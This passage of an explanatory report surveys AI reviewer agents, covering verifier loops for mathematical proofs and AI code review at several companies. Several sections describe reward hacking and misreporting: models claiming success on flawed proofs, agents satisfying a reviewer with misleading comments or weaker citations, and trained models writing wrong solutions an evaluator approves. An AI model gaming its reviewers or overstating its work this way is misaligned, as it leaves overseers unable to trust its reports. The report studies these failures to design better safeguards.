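With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. In an earlier test by the evaluation project MathArena, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked its best, reaching accuracies of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. This comparison favours the loop because the two procedures didn't use matched amounts of computation. The second pass also gave each model a fresh reasoning budget before any verifier had looked at the proof. Huang and Yang saw clear improvement from that pass, so some of the gain may come from the extra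 reasoning.

MathArena later ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition held after its release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone. This is stronger evidence than the Olympiad result because outsiders ran the test on new problems, but it still measures the whole pipeline.

Huang and Yang also didn't measure how often the verifier was right. They say, from long use, that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to gaps that no mathematician would mind. The five-pass rule guards against occasional misses, and the step that removes mistaken complaints keeps the rule from rejecting too many good proofs. None of the three models solved Problem 6, even with the loop. Gemini's attempted proof relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie on a grid.

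### Training a reviewer to report real faults

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reviewer instead of relying on a prompt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the reviewer to predict those scores. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score $s$ and the reviewer gave it $s'$, the reviewer's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

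Under this reward, a verifier could give a flawed proof the correct low score, cite faults that don't exist, and still receive full reward. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of reviews. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented faults earns little. The average quality rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained just as accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the true improvement could be smaller.

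The model that wrote the proofs had trouble judging them. When it produced a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained it to assess itself honestly. Leaving aside a factor for correct formatting, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,q,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $q$ is the meta-verifier's rating of that self-assessment. A worthless proof that claims to be perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns up to 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns up to 1. Admitting failure thus pays better than bluffing, and success pays best.

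After training, one model both wrote and reviewed the proofs. On problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, its proofs improved as Shao and colleagues raised the limit from one attempt to eight, though their own verifier again judged the results. For the hardest contests, they started with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. In every round they kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight reviews, and the model wrote a new proof from each pair. They stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds.

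That rule would be useless with the reviewer in the earlier example, which passes good work 90% of the time. A good proof would survive all 64 reviews about once in 850 attempts. To survive them half the time, it would have to pass each review about 99% of the time. The rule makes sense only for a reviewer that rarely raises a false alarm, which is what the meta-verifier was meant to produce.

Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American university competition where the best human score was 90. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and for the others the model usually identified the real flaws. On these contest problems, approval under this rule agreed well with expert judgment. However, the method used thousands of reviews per problem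 and a specially trained model, a very different setup from asking an ordinary model whether a code change looks finished.

### From contests to research

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes several loops for research mathematics that he helped to develop. In one of them, Rethlas, the author agent keeps its context from round to round, including partial results and dead ends. The referee starts fresh for each submission and receives only the draft and its references. The loop ends when a referee reports no critical errors and no gaps. On one problem about matroids (structures that generalise independence), none of three runs produced a draft that the referee accepted.

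A larger system, Danus, solved that problem in about five days. Several agents proved small facts in parallel, and each fact that a fresh verifier accepted became available for later proofs. The result depended on 499 of the 3,157 accepted facts. If each accepted fact had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a proof that needed 499 of them would have a 39% chance of containing an error. Liu reports that Danus's verifier occasionally accepts wrong facts. When someone discovers one, the system withdraws it and everything that depends on it.

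In response, Liu and his collaborators built a stricter reviewer called OSVerify. One agent breaks the proof into parts and identifies possible errors, and another judges whether each error is real and serious. The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs that each method rejected when limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a weak model chosen deliberately.

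| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote among 16 reviews | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means the method could stay within the 5% limit on false rejections only by accepting every proof. Repeating the same review sixteen times helped, but dividing the work between two agents helped more with the same amount of computation. Each test set has only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the limit allows just one or two false rejections and the exact percentages are uncertain. FirstProof-Eval, drawn from mathematicians' current research, is the closest to real use, and even the best version accepted more than a third of its invalid proofs.

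Stronger models have found errors that repeated ordinary reviews missed. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude and GPT models found nothing wrong in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory before OSVerify found an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked in eleven of the company's preprints, and that experts confirmed the mistakes. According to Liu, the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. These cases show that an error can remain after many clean reviews, but the system's developers selected them, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses an error that another reviewer would catch.

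Repeated approval by a reviewer model does not amount to a formal proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes systems like Danus, where a language model decides what to accept, from those where a program checks proofs written in a formal language. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes a system for applied mathematics in which the agent revises until the verifier approves. The paper warns that the resulting proofs may contain errors and need human evaluation.

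### Satisfying the reviewer instead of the requirement

The agent learns from a reviewer's comments what is wrong with the work and what this reviewer tends to flag. In the invoice example, a reviewer might object that nothing shows who may download an invoice. The agent could add an ownership check. It could instead add a code comment saying that another part of the system verifies ownership, which might get through the next review while the endpoint still leaks invoices. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the loop keeps whichever change ends the reviewer's objections.

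Liu describes a mild case. Rethlas requires its author agent to quote in full every outside theorem it relies on. One proof needed a theorem from a book, and quoting it would have meant reproducing copyrighted text. The agent instead cited a theorem from a freely available survey, but that theorem's statement left out the part the proof needed. The citation met the formal requirement without showing that the proof's foundations were sound, which was the rule's purpose.

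The effect can build up over a few rounds without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 revised 23 human-written college application essays for five rounds each and also judged the results. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, who rated the essays lower in the last round. Only the scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising from both the judge and the humans. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human raters' scores were rising again by the end.

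Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The judge's scores diverged from the humans' when both saw the same history. When they saw different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A separate copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones. This supports using a fresh reviewer, but the separate copy never gave the author feedback, so the author had no opportunity to adapt to it. The experiment also used 2023 models and tested a matter of taste, where a judge has little to check its impressions against.

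Training a model against a reviewer puts much more pressure on it to win approval than five rounds of comments do. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training the model learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for as few as 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

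That result isn't a forecast for a coding agent on its tenth revision, because revising output doesn't change the model's weights. It does suggest the same kind of safeguard, namely some evidence the agent can't influence. For code, hidden tests provide that evidence. For proofs, the designers can at least fix the statement to be proved. Rethlas requires every draft to end with the original theorem word for word, so an agent can't satisfy the reviewer by proving something weaker. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tells its final verifier to judge a proof against the original problem as well as for internal consistency.

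### Repairs that add new faults

Each revision can also damage work that was sound. Suppose a version has $n_t$ faults, the reviewer finds a share $R$ of them and raises $A$ false alarms, and the agent edits the work in response to every finding. If each edit adds a new fault with probability $g$, the next version has on average

$$n_{t+1} = n_t - R\,n_t + g\,(R\,n_t + A)$$

faults. The invoice review in the first section found two of five faults and raised two false alarms. If one edit in five adds a fault, the next version has 3.8 faults, and the version after five rounds has 1.8. But the number never approaches zero. It levels off where repairs and new damage balance, at

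$$n^* = \frac{gA}{R(1-g)},$$

which is 1.25 here. Work that starts with fewer faults than this gets worse on average. Halving the false alarms halves the limit, so checking findings before anyone acts on them, as Huang and Yang's pipeline can, does more than save time.

False alarms also interfere with the most natural stopping rule, which is to revise until the reviewer reports no faults. If a reviewer raises two false alarms per review on average, at random, even perfect work gets a clean report only about one time in seven. The agent would keep changing perfect work until a review happened to contain no false alarms. Stopping when there are no confirmed, serious faults avoids much of this.

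In a case from Liu's notes, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and another model had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Liu doesn't say whether the repair introduced that error or it was in the original draft. Either way, a reviewer that checked only whether the first error was fixed would probably have missed the second, so the whole argument needs to be reviewed again after a major repair.

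### How many rounds, and with which reviewer?

None of these studies establishes a best number of rounds. For most of Pan and colleagues' criteria, human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in later ones, whereas DeepSeek's proofs were still improving when the limit was eight attempts. Errors in proofs are definite, and DeepSeek had trained its model to recognise them. It seems reasonable to allow more rounds when the reviewer can support its complaints with evidence, and fewer when they are matters of preference.

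Rajasekaran's experiments with web page design show that a low limit on rounds can stop an agent before it finds a better idea. He ran 5 to 15 rounds per page and often preferred a middle version to the last one. But for a Dutch museum's website, the agent abandoned its conventional design in the tenth round and built a gallery that visitors could walk through, the most original result he describes. If every version is kept, the agent can run for more rounds without losing a good earlier version. Liu suggests 20 rounds for a first attempt with Rethlas and OSVerify, after which the user can resume the run. That is a developer's rule of thumb for hard proofs, and such a limit mainly controls spending and sets a point for a person to look at the work.

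A new reviewer each round reads the current version without having accepted parts of it before. Rethlas and Danus both work this way, but Liu doesn't compare them with versions that keep the same referee, so the best direct evidence is still Pan and colleagues' small experiment. But a new reviewer doesn't know which complaints the agent has already disproved, and may raise them again. If one approval ends the loop, changing reviewers also gives bad work another chance to pass each round, as in the calculation where it passed 83% of the time.

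A team can reduce that risk by adding a final check after the first approval. Several new reviewers, whose comments the agent has never seen, examine the same unchanged version, which must pass all or most of their reviews. If any of them confirms a serious fault, the revised version has to go through the whole final check again, because the old version's passes are weak evidence about the new one.

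## What do reviewer agents catch and miss in working software teams?

Reviewer agents now check most or all code changes at several software companies, and developers act on many of their comments. The companies below publish how much the agents review, what that costs and how developers respond, but none has published how many faults still reached users or compared fresh-context review with same-session self-review on real work. Independent researchers have found acceptance rates from under 1% to 73% in public repositories, depending on the tool and how they define acceptance.

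### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, describes its AI code review system in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). All the figures are the company's own. Its engineers first tried several existing review tools, many of which worked well but weren't flexible enough for a company its size. They then gave a model a diff and one broad prompt to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

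Cloudflare instead built a system that launches up to seven specialist reviewers for each merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. The specialists cover areas such as security, performance, code quality and documentation. Each one works in its own session and can search the repository. Its prompt also lists what to ignore, so the security reviewer, for example, must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of its prompts. Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* reports that an OpenAI engineer also divided the work, using separate sessions for interface consistency, architecture and bugs.

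At Cloudflare, a coordinator agent combines duplicate findings and drops speculative ones, reading the source code when it is unsure. It then decides whether to approve the change, blocking the merge for a critical finding but not for a single warning. Changes of up to ten lines usually get only the coordinator and one general reviewer, while any change to login or encryption code gets the full set of reviewers.

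Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The average review cost $1.19, and the median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The agents reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The number of distinct problems was lower, because when the coordinator reviews the next version of a merge request, it has to repeat any finding the author hasn't fixed.

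Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct. Its breakdown by reviewer includes 7,425 critical findings, but the agents assigned that rating themselves. (The company also writes that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%. Its own table gives the code quality reviewer 8.6%.)

Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and they did so 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. This suggests that the system rarely held up work that engineers urgently wanted to merge. The low rate doesn't mean they agreed with the other findings, because most findings don't block a merge. Engineers can ignore them or reply "won't fix", which the agent treats as settling the matter. Some overrides may also have been for urgent repairs or model outages rather than disputed findings.

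### OpenAI and Anthropic review their own code

OpenAI and Anthropic also report their own results, and both sell the reviewers they describe. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. They don't say how many of the remaining comments were wrong and how many were correct but unimportant.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the results by who wrote the code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Since the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, this is a rare published result on a model reviewing its own work in daily use. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the two groups of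 pull requests may differ.

The share of review comments that lead to a change doesn't measure errors that the writer and reviewer both miss. If both overlook a missing ownership check in an invoice endpoint, the reviewer makes no comment, so the share stays the same.

In OpenAI's test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and Codex would produce this pattern, though Codex's bugs may just be harder to find. The known bugs came from an earlier reviewer model's comments, which people had confirmed, so the test leaves out any bug that the earlier model missed, including those that both reviewer models would miss.

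Anthropic's Code Review uses several agents that each look for a different class of problem. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes a further step that checks their findings against how the code actually behaves. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The agents found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. Anthropic doesn't give separate results for code that Claude wrote.

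The rise from 16% to 54% shows that more changes get comments, but an agent that commented on every change would reach 100% even if its comments were useless. The figure of less than 1% counts only the findings that engineers mark as incorrect. If an engineer ignores a false alarm, OpenAI's measure counts it against the reviewer but Anthropic's doesn't, so the two companies' figures can't be used to compare their reviewers' accuracy.

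Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25 on average and take about 20 minutes, much more than Cloudflare's. Nobody has published a test of both systems on the same changes, so it's unclear whether the more expensive reviews find more real problems.

Both companies report that their agents have caught serious faults. Anthropic describes a one-line change that would have broken logins for a production service. The engineer later said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. A developer writing on techtrenches.dev reports a fault, much like the one in the invoice example, that let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier in the request. A review subagent caught it in code written by another instance of the same model. So a separate instance can catch a serious fault that the same model introduced, but such stories can't show how often this happens, because faults that nobody notices don't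 get reported.

### How developers respond in public repositories

Researchers can study public repositories without relying on a vendor's figures. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang et al., 2025) compared comments from early review tools with human comments in the same projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) tracked replacement code that reviewers proposed. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) counted how often people marked discussions of an agent's comments as resolved.

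| Study | Sample | What counts as acceptance | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5,652 comments in 51 repositories | A model judges that a later change addressed the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 113,684 code suggestions in 300 projects | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% | 56.5% |
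| Cynthia and colleagues | 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% | Not measured |

The tools that Sun and colleagues studied mostly ran on older OpenAI models and had little context beyond the diff, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The design of the tool still mattered, since developers addressed 6.5% to 19.2% of comments from tools that pointed to particular lines but at most 4.2% from tools that reviewed a whole file at once.

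Zhong and colleagues used a strict measure that counts a suggestion as unadopted if the developer doesn't use the proposed code, even when the suggestion identifies a real problem. Of the 383 unadopted agent suggestions they examined, 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0%, the comment was useful but the developer fixed the problem a different way.

Marking a discussion as resolved is a much looser test. A developer may do it after fixing a fault or just to clear the comment from the page. The measure can also miss useful comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which people had replied, and the developer had accepted the agent's advice in about a quarter of them. The paper also gives a cutoff of December 2023 for the pull requests, before some of these agents existed, so it's unclear which versions were studied.

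Rates of 16.6% and 72.9% can therefore both be accurate. The same problem affects other research on agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies using the same dataset have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and repositories they included.

The repositories also contain a little evidence on agents reviewing their own code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code. A related change followed without further discussion in 30.9% of these conversations, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed human-written code. These figures give no sign that developers find an agent's comments less useful when the code is agent-written. But the study doesn't record whether the agent reviewed in a fresh session,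 and it can't count the faults the agent failed to mention.

Benchmarks built from real changes can count missed bugs because the researchers already know some of the bugs in those changes. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best agent's first five findings missed about 28% of the known bugs. SWE-PRBench mainly measures agreement with human reviewers' comments. Neither test measures whether a developer would have believed a correct finding and acted on it.

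### What the agents don't know

Agents often object to code that developers wrote that way on purpose. Of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, 112 were unresolved for this reason and 67 because the suggestion was incorrect. In one case, an agent objected that an alert stayed on the screen too long, and the developer replied that it was supposed to stay until the next page load. A reviewer that sees only the code can't tell such a choice from a mistake.

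People also ask about the code more often than agents do. Zhong and colleagues classified 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code as attempts to understand it, such as asking why a change removes something. More than 95% of the agents' comments reported defects or suggested improvements. An agent that only looks for errors in how the author carried out a change won't discover that the team shouldn't make the change at all.

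Cloudflare acknowledges similar limits in its agents, which lack the full history of why engineers designed a system a certain way. They can report that a change alters an interface, but they can't confirm that every program using it has been updated to match. They also struggle with bugs that appear only when events happen in a particular order. Cloudflare hasn't measured how often the agents miss these problems, and it says the system doesn't replace human review.

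The developer on techtrenches.dev describes a mistake that two review subagents both missed. A single setting stopped logged-out visitors from copying or rating a message. Rating has to be restricted because it writes to the database, but copying text is harmless. One subagent called the restriction correct, and the other called the code clean. The developer saw that the two actions needed separate rules, and the same model then easily made the change in two lines.

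### Faults that reach users

An accepted comment isn't the same as a prevented failure. The author may have accepted a better variable name, or fixed a bug that a test would have caught an hour later. Comments also say nothing about the faults that the reviewer missed. A team that wants to know whether its reviews work needs to know how many faults get past them. For changes that went through review type $k$, that is

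$$\text{escape rate}_k = \frac{\text{faults found after release and traced to those changes}}{\text{number of those changes}}.$$

To calculate this, a company has to record whether each change was reviewed in the same session or in a fresh context, and by the same model or a different one, then trace later failures back to the changes that caused them. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic publish no such figures. Trębacz and colleagues come closest, reporting that fewer merged changes now need subsequent bug fixes, but they give no numbers.

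Simply comparing escape rates could also mislead, because Cloudflare sends its most sensitive changes to the full set of reviewers. Those changes might cause the most failures even if the full set catches the largest share of faults.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available data. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one unnamed software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the study period, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI had risen from about 19% to about 84%, while the share reviewed by any human had fallen from 89% to 68%.

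The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly over the same period. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. If the invoice endpoint leaked documents for six months, for example, the team would probably fix it with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and the fix would come after the study's follow-up window of one or two weeks.

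The share of pull requests that are reversed can also fall while the number of reversals rises. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by about 40%, while pull requests per developer rose by 80%. Users are affected by the number of failures, however much code the team produces. The study also doesn't compare different kinds of AI review, so it can't show what a fresh context contributed.

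### When people stop reading

Coding agents have given human reviewers much more to read. Anthropic says code output per engineer tripled in a year, and OpenAI says its engineers who use Codex merge about 70% more pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. Reviewer agents add to the reading, since review bots wrote about half of the comments at that company.

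The reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. A typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't show how many people were relying on the agent. The extra workload might have had the same effect without any AI review.

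Teams may be tempted to treat a change as approved when the reviewer reports no problems. Anthropic's reviewer posts a short confirmation when it finds nothing, and Cloudflare's can approve the change itself. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites earlier research on people trusting AI suggestions too much and becoming less vigilant in review.

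Skimming a change after the agent gives it a clean report could cancel out the benefit of using the agent. Suppose a careful reader catches 50% of faults, and an agent independently catches 40%. If the person only skims after a clean report and catches 10% of what the agent missed, together they catch 46% of faults, fewer than the careful reader would catch alone.

| Who reviews | Faults that get through, out of 100 |
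|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| Agent alone | 60 |
| Person reading carefully | 50 |
| Agent, then a person skimming | 54 |
| Agent, then a person reading carefully | 30 |

With these invented figures, slightly more faults get through if adding the agent leads a careful reader to skim. If the agent caught 70% of faults, only 27 would get through even if the reader skimmed. A team therefore needs to know how many faults its agent misses before deciding how much human reading to give up. Even the weaker agent is a clear gain for a change that nobody would have read.

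He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, as well as targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can merge without human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. For example, a team could require a person to read every change to code that controls access to customers' documents, including the invoice endpoint, even when the agent finds nothing wrong.
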